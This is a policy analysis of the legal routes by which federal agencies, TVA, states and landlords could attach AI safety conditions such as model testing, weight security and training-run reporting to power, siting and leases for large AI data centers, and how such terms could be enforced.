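The Federal Power Act requires the rates and terms of transmission service to be "just and reasonable". The same standard applies to practices that directly affect rates, and the Supreme Court has stressed the word "directly". Almost anything a large customer does affects electricity prices a little, so without this limit FERC could regulate most of the economy.

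A grid operator can propose a new term, and FERC then decides whether the term is just and reasonable. If FERC wants to impose a term itself, it must first show that the existing rules are unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. To require model testing in PJM, FERC would have to find that PJM's transmission rules were defective because they let a data center connect without testing its models. Evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon wouldn't support that finding, because it has no bearing on transmission service.

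The act also forbids undue discrimination, so a grid operator may treat customers differently only for reasons relevant to the service. The 50-megawatt threshold is easy to defend because a large load can disturb the grid in ways that a small one can't. But suppose two data centers each draw one gigawatt, in the same pattern, from the same substation. One belongs to a company that submits its models to CAISI, the government's testing center, and the other to a company that refuses. Both affect the grid in the same way, so a rule that connected only the first would probably violate the ban on undue discrimination.

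FERC's recent decisions suggest that it would be cautious about tying grid connection to AI safety. In October it found that PJM's curtailment plan might be discriminatory, even though the plan sorted customers by whether they brought new generation, which is plainly related to electricity. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that in March FERC rejected a complaint in which PJM's independent market monitor asked it to confirm PJM's power to turn away large loads that PJM couldn't serve reliably.

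The March ruling doesn't settle whether PJM has that power. NYSRC (2026), New York's reliability council, quotes FERC as finding the complaint "procedurally inadequate" but recognizing it raised important issues. Still, if a grid operator can't be sure it may refuse a customer for lack of electricity, it has little basis for refusing one over AI safety.

### The limits set by NAACP v. FPC

In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court agreed without dissent with FERC's predecessor, the Federal Power Commission, that the commission had no power to ban racial discrimination in hiring by the companies it regulated. The NAACP had asked for the ban on public-interest grounds. An advocate for AI conditions might make a similar argument, since the Federal Power Act repeatedly mentions the public interest.

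The Court held that the words "public interest" didn't let the commission promote the public welfare in general. Their meaning depended on the act's purposes, mainly encouraging plentiful supplies of electricity at reasonable prices. Ending discrimination was an important national goal, but Congress hadn't given the commission that job.

The Court did let the commission act on discrimination that raised the cost of power. For example, if a utility had to pay damages to workers it had discriminated against, the commission could stop it from passing that cost on to customers.

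This gives supporters their best argument for an AI safety duty under FERC's rate powers. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines for a new data center, and two years later a court closes the site because a model trained there caused a disaster. If the developer can't pay, other customers may have to cover the rest of the $500 million. Testing the model might have prevented the disaster, so FERC could argue a testing duty protects electricity rates.

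But FERC can deal with that risk more simply by making the customer post enough financial security to cover the cost of the lines. The June orders already push grid operators to require this. The money protects ratepayers whether the site closes because of a dangerous model, a bankruptcy or a fire, so a court would ask why FERC also needed to inspect the model.

Opponents can also cite a case about dams in Quebec. Cree communities objected when FERC let a US subsidiary of Hydro-Québec sell power at market prices, because they feared the sales would lead to more dams and damage their land. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the act's rate provisions don't protect the communities' environmental interests. Since the court didn't count harm from producing the electricity, harm from a product that a customer makes with it is unlikely to count either.

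Courts have also become less willing to accept broad readings of old statutes. Since 2024, they have had to interpret unclear laws without deferring to agencies. FERC would have to persuade judges that a 1935 act gives it power over AI models.

### Reliability and cybersecurity

A part of the act that Congress added in 2005 gives FERC a stronger basis for narrower duties. It lets FERC approve and enforce standards for the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid, and it expressly includes cybersecurity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards. FERC can order NERC to write a standard that addresses a problem, then approve it or send it back.

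Reliability standards apply to users of the grid as well as its owners and operators. They also apply in Texas, where FERC's rate powers mostly don't, so one could cover the Abilene data center.

Data centers are already a reliability problem for the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data center load to switch to backup power almost at once. A sudden loss of demand can push the grid's voltage and frequency too high, just as losing a power plant can push them too low.

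On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to address the risks from "computational loads", a category that includes AI data centers. NERC responded in October by asking FERC to let it register the owners and operators of these loads, according to Troutman Energy Report. Registration would let NERC write standards for these companies directly, instead of relying on the utilities that serve them.

A cybersecurity standard for large data centers would be easy to justify, because a hacker who controlled the power equipment at a gigawatt site could switch the whole load off and on. NERC's cybersecurity standards already require utilities to check the backgrounds of people with access to important control systems, restrict entry to the equipment and report attacks. The same measures would make some kinds of break-in at data centers harder.

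Security rules for a data center's power controls wouldn't necessarily protect the model weights. Good practice is to keep those controls on a separate network from the servers, so a company could secure the controls and still leave the weights exposed. Stealing the weights wouldn't disturb the grid, which makes a weight-security standard hard to defend as a reliability measure.

FERC could argue that AI models themselves threaten the grid, since a model that can break into utilities' computers plainly does. This argument fits the statute better than one about biological weapons, because the 2005 provision defines reliable operation to include avoiding blackouts caused by cyberattacks. But a hacker can use the model from anywhere, and a company that trained it in another country, or with power from its own gas turbines, would create the same danger without using the American grid. FERC could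 more easily require utilities to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks, which would help regardless of who built the model.

FERC might have more success with a test for AI software that controls a data center's electricity use. A program that can move a large training job from Virginia to Ohio in seconds can also move hundreds of megawatts of demand, so a grid operator has good reason to check how it behaves when something fails. This would test an AI system, but only for grid failures, and the company could still release a model that nobody had checked for other dangers.

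### What grid rules could reveal about training

Reporting conditions fit FERC's powers better than safety conditions do. Training AI models causes power swings, so a grid operator has a reason to know when a site is doing it. FERC suggested in June that applicants should submit data on a load's characteristics. A tariff could probably require a site to give notice before starting any training run that uses more than, say, 100 megawatts.

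The equipment that FERC wants could also help check those notices. According to White & Case, the June orders call for large loads to pay for phasor measurement units, which record the state of the grid. These typically report at least 30 times a second. The training detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested needed only two readings a second, so a grid operator might be able to detect training at a site without installing anything else.

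Batteries and on-site turbines could still hide some training. The readings would also belong to the grid operator, which has no duty to look for AI training and may have to keep customer data confidential. CAISI would need a legal right to see the readings.

The readings also would not show which company was training a model. PJM's new registry could record the developer's name, but FERC would need an electricity-related reason to require it. One possible reason is that the developer, not the landlord, decides when a training run starts and stops.

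### What Congress could change

Congress could give FERC the missing authority. So far it has concentrated on electricity costs, and even there it has struggled to pass anything.

Under the standard in the Ratepayer Protection Act, customers that need at least 100 megawatts would pay the full added cost of the power plants and lines built to serve them, according to *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026). The House passed the bill 417–3 in September 2026. On September 30 it got 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed to advance.

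The bill would have required utility regulators to consider adopting the standard, according to the Associated Press in Salina Post's *Despite Moran, Marshall's vote Data Center Bill falls short in Senate* (2026). Regulators could have rejected it, so the bill wouldn't have made any data center pay. Many states were already moving toward such a standard, and Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" that change.

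An earlier effort was weaker still. In March 2026 the White House promoted the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a nonbinding promise by technology companies to pay for the power their data centers need.

The Senate vote is poor evidence that senators oppose conditions on data centers. Democrats blocked the bill partly because they thought it didn't go far enough, and the election was weeks away. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, proposed instead that Congress direct FERC to issue rules for large loads.

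Congress could use either model for AI safety. It could require state regulators to consider making model testing a condition of electric service to frontier AI data centers. In 1982, the Supreme Court upheld a similar requirement that state regulators consider federal electricity standards, so this approach is legally safe. But a state that wanted more data centers could decline to adopt the condition.

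An expanded version of Heinrich's approach would be much stronger. A law could bar utilities from serving a new frontier AI data center above 100 megawatts until CAISI certified that its developer had submitted its models for testing. FERC would check for the certificate and wouldn't need to judge the models. Hydropower licensing is a precedent. FERC generally can't license a dam until the state certifies that the project will meet water-quality standards, and FERC must include the state's conditions in the license.

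Such a law could cover Texas too, because Congress's power over interstate commerce is broader than the authority it has given FERC. It would not cover sites that never connect to the grid, though Epoch AI finds that nearly all sites eventually do.

An AI condition lacks the political appeal of a rule about electricity bills. Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supported the bill's principle but wanted it to apply beyond data centers. A testing rule could not be broadened this way because it has to single out AI. If Congress did agree on testing, it could require it directly, so the main benefit of tying it to grid connection would be that officials could check for compliance before a site opens.

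### When the government sells the power

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) can put terms in its contracts without a new law. TVA is a federal corporation that generates electricity for Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. Its own board sets its rates, and it is exempt from the rate and discrimination rules that limit FERC.

The 1933 law that created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) lets its board add terms to power contracts if it judges them necessary or desirable for the law's purposes, which include national defense and the region's industrial development. The law also makes sales to industry secondary to serving homes and farms, so a data center would have a weak claim that TVA must supply it on ordinary terms.

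TVA could therefore make a reasonable case for requiring a large AI customer to protect its model weights from foreign governments. A customer could reply that Congress mentioned national defense because TVA was taking over government plants built to make explosives at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. A duty to test models for national-security risks would face the same objection, and a duty unrelated to security would have less support in the law.

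TVA already makes individual decisions about large AI sites. In November 2024 its board allowed Memphis's utility to deliver 150 megawatts to xAI's first data center in the city. TVA's policy at the time required a board vote on new loads above 100 megawatts. The board could have asked xAI for commitments on its models before voting. That opportunity mattered because xAI has its own turbines and is otherwise hard to influence through grid access.

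The Energy Department has similar opportunities through four power marketing administrations, which sell electricity from federal dams. The largest, Bonneville, supplies much of the Pacific Northwest. The administrations sell mostly to local public utilities and cooperatives, so the utility would have to include any AI safety obligation in its contract with the data center.

Congress has attached conditions to this power before. Since 1980, public utilities have generally been unable to use Bonneville's cheapest power to serve a new customer that adds 10 average megawatts or more of demand. A 1992 law required customers of the Western Area Power Administration, another of the agencies, to plan how they would meet future energy needs, including by saving energy. Both conditions concern electricity, but they show the government can attach duties to the power it sells. Without a similar law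 for AI, the Energy Department would have to rely on its general contracting authority.

These suppliers have limited reach. A 1959 law largely confines TVA to the area it served in 1957, so a developer who dislikes its terms can build in Texas or Ohio. Federal dams produce a fixed amount of power, and existing customers have claims on most of it.

TVA's terms could also change with the president, who appoints its board. In 2025 Trump removed enough members to leave the board without a quorum for much of the year. A president who wanted AI companies to accept safety testing could choose members who would ask for it, and the next president could replace them. A duty in a signed contract would be harder to undo than a board policy, and TVA can sign power contracts for up to 20 years.

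## Can states attach safety conditions to power and sites?

A state legislature could probably make an AI data center's power, permits or tax breaks depend on meeting safety duties, because federal law leaves retail electricity and most land use to the states. No state appears to have done so. The data center laws that states passed in 2026 mostly concern electricity bills, water, the grid and effects on neighbors. California and New York imposed their AI safety duties directly on developers.

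### Rates, zoning and taxes

A state utility commission approves utilities' rates and contract terms. It generally has to keep those terms reasonable and treat similar customers alike. In July 2025, for example, Ohio's commission approved special terms for new data centers above 25 megawatts in one utility's territory. To protect other customers, the terms require these data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

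A state commission that demanded model testing would face much the same objection as FERC, because an untested model costs no more to supply with electricity than a tested one. But a legislature can expand its commission's authority. A Delaware bill described by McGuireWoods would require a "certificate to operate" for sites that use 30 megawatts or more and connect to PJM's grid. If a statute made an AI safety duty a requirement for such a certificate, the commission could enforce it.

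Zoning boards may consider what a building does to its surroundings, such as noise, traffic, water use and height. Under the *Nollan* rule, a permit condition has to address harm from the project itself, so a county could require quieter generators but probably not tests of AI models for biological-weapons risks. A developer can promise more in a development agreement, a contract that fixes the zoning rules for a project in exchange for benefits to the community. A county that wanted a testing duty would have its best chance in such an agreement, if state law allowed the term. Local officials can bargain with their power to block projects. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found that towns were succeeding in blocking data centers while state bills struggled to pass.

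Legislatures have the most freedom with tax exemptions, because no developer is entitled to one. Texas exempts a qualifying data center's equipment from state sales tax if the project brings at least $200 million of investment and 20 jobs. The state could also require the developer to protect model weights. By the Carnegie estimate, typical state incentives are worth about $3.4 billion to a one-gigawatt site, which is enough that many developers would accept a fairly expensive requirement to keep them.

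But states are starting to give up this leverage, because a state that repeals its exemption can no longer attach conditions to it. Nine of the 47 data center measures that states adopted in the 2026 legislative sessions by the end of July cut existing incentives (Bernard 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone furthest in imposing legal duties on large electricity users. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, enacted in June 2025, requires the state's Public Utility Commission to set standards for new or expanded connections above 75 megawatts at a single site. Seventy-five megawatts is enough to power about 17,000 of Nvidia's current GPUs. The commission may lower the threshold but not raise it.

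A developer that wants to connect a one-gigawatt data center in Texas must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the land, and make a financial commitment toward the transmission lines it needs. It must also disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change, delay or drop this one. This helps the utility spot projects that may never be built. The developer can withhold commercially sensitive details, and it doesn't have to disclose requests in other states.

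The law doesn't require backup generators, but developers must disclose any they have. A further rule applies if those generators can't export power to the grid and can together serve at least half of the site's demand. In an emergency, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, can have such a site switch to its generators or cut its load, but only after ERCOT has used nearly all of its other market services. The rule would apply to the gigawatt site if it had 600 megawatts of diesel generators, but not if it had 400.

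Both versions of the site could still lose power as a last resort. Before connecting most large customers to high-voltage lines after 2025, the utility must have a plan and any equipment needed to cut their load when the grid runs short. A separate voluntary program pays customers of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand with 24 hours' notice.

When a new large load would share a connection with an existing power plant, ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or add conditions that protect reliability. If the commission misses the deadline, the project goes ahead. The commission has adopted a rule for this process, according to the Texas Register. In July 2026 the commission allowed an AI data center beside a wind farm on the condition that it cut its load rapidly in emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center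 co-location next to wind farm*).

On September 18, 2026, the commission adopted the main connection standards in a softer form than its March draft. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a nonrefundable fee and extended the deadlines for projects to start using power. The fee would have been $50,000 per megawatt, according to *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026), or $50 million for the gigawatt site. By the Carnegie estimate, about three days of delay would cost the same. The extended deadlines may matter more, because a customer can now fall 24 months behind schedule before its utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT.

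Texas also requires data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances on the grid. An industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* put the cost at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $500 million to $1 billion per gigawatt. If that is right, Texas already imposes a duty about as expensive as some serious security measures. Large power users dispute ERCOT's authority to impose it.

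None of this would let the commission demand model testing. Senate Bill 6 directs it to support business development, limit wasted spending on infrastructure and keep the grid reliable, so an AI safety duty would need a new law. Cities may be an exception, because the law bars the commission from limiting the authority of city-owned utilities and cooperatives to add their own "electric service requirements" for large loads. San Antonio's utility might cite that clause to require an AI customer to protect its model weights, though the customer could argue that this has nothing to do with electric service.

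### The pauses in Texas and New York

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott stopped Texas data centers from moving toward a grid connection until the state had audited them. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) warns that the state will deny a connection to any project that doesn't comply. ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*. The pause was still in place when the commission adopted its standards in September.

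The audit is a reporting condition with a severe penalty. According to DLA Piper (2026), developers must disclose financial assistance, power use, water use, community impact, and ownership and controlling interests. The ownership disclosures could help officials identify foreign investors, which was also the purpose of Biden's investor term. But none of the five categories covers the models, and none clearly covers a tenant that trains them. The audit also applies to cryptocurrency mines, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

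On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses state environmental permits for one year for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*. The pause covers incomplete applications while the state studies the effects of data centers in general, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. *New York State E.O. 62* (isoclivecivic, 2026) lists the order's concerns as electricity, water, the local environment, reliability and who pays for infrastructure.

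In June, New York's legislature had already passed a broader bill with its own one-year moratorium, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The bill had still not reached Hochul on December 2 (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

Very few state measures appear to mention AI safety. Bernard reviewed 473 state and federal bills on data centers and found that concern about AI as a product was "almost entirely absent" from the state bills, even though it motivates some of the activists who oppose construction. The main exception in Congress is the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill.

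### Regulating the developer instead

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

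New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. Hochul approved this AI safety law and a data center pause within seven months of each other, and kept AI safety out of the pause.

| Measure | Who owes the duty | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Texas Senate Bill 6** | Loads above 75 MW, and their utilities | Cost and reliability |
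| **Texas audit** | Data centers seeking a connection to the main grid | Reliability, water and community impact |
| **New York Executive Order 62** | Data centers of 50 MW or more | Cost, water, reliability and local environment |
| **California SB 53** | Frontier AI developers | AI safety |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Large frontier AI developers | AI safety |

Regulating developers avoids the landlord-tenant and portability problems described earlier. A company can't escape the duty by training in another state, and the duty doesn't have to relate to electricity or land use. California can reach most of the leading US developers this way because they have headquarters or customers there, even if they build their largest data centers elsewhere. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, similarly emphasize holding companies accountable.

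But both laws mainly make companies disclose their safety practices and keep their own promises. Neither requires a company to submit models to outside testers or gives the state a meter or inspector at the data center. A state could combine the two approaches by giving its tax exemption only to sites whose AI tenants comply with SB 53 and let the state see records of large training runs.

### Can Washington override state laws?

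By late 2026 the federal government had threatened state AI laws but had not passed a statute overriding them. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither a president nor the commission can override state AI laws.

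The courts haven't settled the question. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. EPIC thought the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The timing suggests that federal pressure can weaken a state law without a court victory, although Colorado had its own reasons to revisit the law.

Trump's order called for a federal law to override state AI laws, but told the drafters to exempt state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. This gives some political cover to a state that wants conditions on power or water. But if the state used a building permit to require model testing, the administration would probably call that an AI law.

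Congress has considered increasingly narrow limits on the states. A draft from June 2026 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would instead bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets.

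Under that version, a state probably couldn't get around the ban by requiring data centers to admit only developers who undergo outside audits. It could probably still require guards, protected servers and the names of tenants, since these fall outside the three areas. In return, the bill would impose federal duties stronger than California's. Large developers would need annual audits, and the Commerce Department could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

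In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect the public more than federal law does. Tech companies want a single national rulebook, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act looks unlikely to pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, when it would lapse. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

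Even if Congress gave the federal government sole authority over AI safety, states could probably still restrict data centers for other reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but the Court accepted that California's concern was economic. A state could make a similar defense of a pause on new data centers if its concern was electricity bills, but not if its concern was dangerous models.

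### How far can one state go?

The Constitution also limits what states can do even when Congress hasn't acted. States generally can't discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify. A condition on data centers inside the state is fairly likely to survive a legal challenge if every developer faces the same terms. Texas couldn't exempt Texas-based companies, for example.

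State laws on developers reach further beyond the state's borders, but a 2023 Supreme Court decision makes them easier to defend. The Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. California could similarly defend a law that covered a model trained in Texas and sold in California. Its case would be weaker against a Texas company that used the model only internally and had no business in California.

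Competition between states is a more immediate limit on site conditions. New York had nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in May 2026, about a fortieth of the Texas total in August. Both figures include projects that will never open, but developers can do without New York. The industry worried instead that New York's pause might encourage Democrats elsewhere to add restrictions, according to *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026).

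Texas could ask for more in return for its tax exemption. Suppose it required security that cost $1 billion per gigawatt, and building in the next-best state would take three months longer. By the Carnegie figures, the delay would cost $1.8 billion, so the developer would stay even if the other state offered the same exemption without the security requirement. If the security cost $3 billion, the developer would leave. The developer might also stay in Texas but build without a grid connection, which the American Public Power Association notes would generally avoid ERCOT's process.

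Texas could therefore obtain ownership reports and impose moderate security duties on its own, and California can require disclosure from developers wherever they build. An expensive testing duty tied to sites would need several states. The five states with the most planned on-site power would be a good start, and they could pass matching laws without waiting for Congress. They would also need to share records to catch developers who split a training run across state lines.

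## What can government do if an operator breaks the terms?

An agency can charge the company a penalty, refuse to let it expand, take it to court or end the lease. Ending the lease is the harshest option and probably the least useful, because closing a running data center also hurts lenders, electricity customers and often the agency. A smaller penalty that starts within days is more likely to change the company's behavior.

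### One refused evaluation

Suppose a company leases Energy Department land, runs a one-gigawatt data center there and trains its own models. The lease requires it to give CAISI access to each new model at least 30 days before first use. The company plans to start using a model on April 1, so access is due by March 2. It refuses, arguing that the tests would expose trade secrets.

In its Oak Ridge request, the U.S. Department of Energy reserved a right to end the lease but left the conditions to the final document, which it never signed with anyone. Texas Tech University System's *Ground Lease Agreement* (2025) sets out the steps that the request left open. It leases about 5,769 acres in the Texas Panhandle to Fermi for a campus of data centers and power plants. The landlord is a state university system, so federal terms could differ, but the lease gives some idea of what a developer and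 its lenders expect.

| Step | Who decides | Cost to the company | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, March 3 | The department's contracting officer | Awkward questions from lenders | Almost nothing |
| Time to cure, to May 2 or later | The company, then its lenders | Nothing | An untested model in use from April 1 |
| Daily charge | The contracting officer, if the lease allows it | $150 million a month at $5 million a day | A possible lawsuit over the charge |
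| Termination, July 1 at the earliest | The department | The building, and income while its chips sit idle | Rent, jobs and any computing or power it gets from the site |
| Court | A federal judge | Legal fees, and perhaps an order to hand over the model | Legal fees, and damages if it ended the lease wrongly |

The notice may also put pressure on the company through its lenders, because under the Texas Tech terms it is valid only if the landlord also sends a copy to any lender that has registered its interest. A bank that has lent billions of dollars for the site will want to know why the company is risking its lease over a test.

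The time allowed to fix a breach is a bigger problem. Fermi has 60 days to fix most breaches that don't involve money, and longer if it starts within those 60 days and keeps working. Its lenders then get at least another 60 days. On those terms, our company could use the untested model for three months, hand it over for testing at the end of June and argue that it had fixed the breach. A lease would need a much shorter deadline for this duty, perhaps five days, and would have to treat use without testing as a breach that later testing can't fix.

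Even after July 1, the Texas Tech terms wouldn't let the landlord end the lease because the tenant refused a test. They allow termination for default only if the tenant builds without permission, loses its financing and stops work, goes bankrupt, improperly transfers the lease or control of the company, or owes a large sum. For other breaches, the landlord can sue for money or for an order to perform. It may also fix the problem itself and bill the tenant, but it couldn't run the test without access to the model.

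A daily charge for refusing an evaluation would give the landlord a way to terminate the lease that the refusal alone does not. Once the company has permission to start construction, unpaid sums above $10 million are grounds for termination. If the lease charged $5 million a day, the company would owe more than that on the third day, although it would still have time to pay.

The Energy Department's strongest power at Oak Ridge wouldn't help either. The department could end a lease without appeal if the tenant couldn't fix a risk of foreign influence, but an American company that refuses a test poses no such risk.

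To get the model, the department would have to ask a federal district court to order the company to hand it over. It might get a temporary order within weeks, but a final ruling takes longer. Anthropic waited nearly six months for one after the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, which was quick. If the department ended the lease instead, the company could sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but generally can't give the land back.

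### Who loses when a site closes

A tenant that loses its lease can keep some of its property. The Texas Tech lease lets the tenant remove property that isn't attached to the building. If a federal lease did the same, a company with a $30 billion site could take its computing equipment, worth more than $20 billion, and the AI model. It would forfeit a building and power equipment worth $6 billion to $9 billion, and could lose about $10 billion more for each year the chips sat in storage.

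Under the Oak Ridge terms, the department chooses whether the tenant must demolish the building or leave it to the government without compensation. Demanding demolition would usually be foolish, but if the government keeps the empty data center, it needs a new operator with its own chips.

Lenders negotiate for protection against breaches they didn't commit. If Texas Tech terminates Fermi's lease, Fermi's lender can demand a new one on the same terms within 90 days. The lender has to pay the overdue rent but doesn't have to fix breaches that can't be fixed, so a past refusal to test might no longer have consequences. Fermi can mortgage its lease without asking, but a tenant at Oak Ridge needs written approval from the U.S. Department of Energy before it pledges its lease to a lender or transfers it to another company. A department asked to approve a multi-billion-dollar loan could insist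 that the lender accept a short deadline for model evaluations.

If the government closes a site, other electricity customers may have to pay for the lines and power plants built to serve it. Investors in those plants also lose money because, as IFP observed, an energy project typically takes longer to pay for itself than an AI data center lasts. Job losses would make closure politically difficult too. The U.S. Department of Energy expects the site in Paducah, Kentucky, to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

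Evicting a developer could also leave the Army without backup power, because the Army's latest terms require the developer's power plant to keep the base running through a grid failure. Federal law makes leases of military land revocable at any time by default, but the secretary can leave that provision out of a lease, and few banks would finance a data center that the Army could close at will.

A threat to end a lease is much more credible before construction, because the agency loses little by ending a lease on an empty field. The Texas Tech lease required Fermi to obtain a "notice to proceed" before building, and let the landlord end the lease if Fermi hadn't obtained one by the end of 2026. A federal lease could similarly test the developer's cooperation by requiring it to put an existing model through a CAISI evaluation before breaking ground.

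### Smaller penalties

Once a site is running, the penalty should be large enough to outweigh what the company gains by refusing the tests and small enough that an official would impose it. Suppose the company sees a one-in-five chance that the tests will delay its release by a month, at a cost of $300 million. Refusing them saves it $60 million on average. A charge of $5 million a day cancels that gain in 12 days. The site takes in about $30 million a day even on the lower revenue estimate, so the company could pay the charge without closing it.

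| Penalty | Cost to a company with a one-gigawatt site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge against a deposit** | $150 million a month at $5 million a day | A judge may find the amount excessive |
| **No further expansion** | About $5.4 billion of the new site's value, by the Carnegie estimate, if it delays another gigawatt by a year | No force once the company has finished building |
| **Suspended computing** | Up to $900 million a month | The company may have chips elsewhere |
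| **Power cut by a fifth** | Up to $180 million a month | Hits everyone who uses the site |
| **Clawback** | Whatever help it received | A market-rate lease leaves little to recover |

With a deposit, the agency already holds the money, so the company has to sue to get it back. Oak Ridge tenants would have had to guarantee the cost of demolition before building, and a lease could require a similar guarantee for the AI duties. The agency would need to set the amount carefully, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract charge that is out of proportion to the likely harm. The difficulty of estimating the harm from an untested model helps the agency's case, but a judge could still ask how it chose the $5 million figure. Congress could avoid the question by setting a fine in law.

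An agency can withhold expansion at little cost to itself, but the delay is expensive for a growing company. The company's estimated loss is less than a year's revenue, because a delay postpones costs as well as income. Withholding expansion doesn't disturb existing customers, and the agency needs no court order if the lease makes each new building conditional on the tenant's record. Texas Tech can take back land that Fermi hasn't developed, for any reason, but only after 15 years, which is far too slow for a dispute about an AI model.

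Suspending a developer's access to chips is the most precise penalty when the developer rents them, as OpenAI does from Oracle at Abilene. The Oak Ridge request offers a modest precedent, since one of its possible clauses would let the contracting officer order a tenant to withhold money from a subcontractor involved in kickbacks. A similar clause for AI could let the officer order the tenant to withhold chips from a developer that refused testing. But a month without its main customer could cost the tenant $900 million, which would give it a strong reason to ignore violations unless its contract makes the developer keep paying during a suspension.

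### What happened to the CHIPS Act's conditions

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States, includes a technology clawback that bars recipients from certain joint research and licensing with "foreign entities of concern". Under a Commerce Department rule, a company that breaks this ban may have to repay "up to the full amount of Federal financial assistance", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*. A company can therefore estimate its maximum loss before it signs a research agreement. Officials decide whether to demand repayment, though, and Commerce doesn't appear to have used the clawback against anyone.

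Other conditions were weaker. The AI Now Institute argues that many were never legally binding and that officials rolled them back as they carried out the act. For example, the act only bars companies from spending the subsidy itself on share buybacks. One of the first awards, of $35 million, went to BAE Systems while it was buying back billions of dollars of its own shares. Because money is interchangeable, the restriction changed little. A duty that covers only the chips on federal land has the same flaw if the company can move the sensitive work to another site.

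The government can also give up binding terms. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in Intel and agreed to drop the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion of grants it had already paid. As a shareholder, it could now lose money by punishing the company. But the agreement couldn't repeal the technology clawback, because Congress had written it into the CHIPS Act.

Under the institute's proposed automatic clawbacks, repeat offenders would repay the money with interest and lose any future support. The clawbacks would also cover faster permits. An agency can't take back six months that a developer has already saved, but it could agree on a price for them in advance. Carnegie estimates that six months is worth about $3.5 billion to a one-gigawatt site, so even a tenth of that would be a serious penalty.

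### Cutting the power

State rules generally let a utility disconnect a customer that doesn't pay, tampers with its meter, creates a hazard or breaks the terms of service, usually after a warning. Refusing an AI evaluation isn't grounds for disconnection unless a law or an approved contract makes it so. Without one, a utility that cut the power would be breaking its duty to serve and would probably have to pay for the customer's losses.

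A utility that disconnected a data center would also lose revenue, since a one-gigawatt site pays about $49 million a month for electricity on Epoch AI's assumptions. The utility has no staff who can judge whether an evaluation was adequate, and it gains nothing if the model is safe. If lawmakers want to use disconnection, CAISI or a court should decide whether a breach has occurred, and the utility should only carry out the order. The law would also have to protect the utility from lawsuits and specify who covers its lost revenue.

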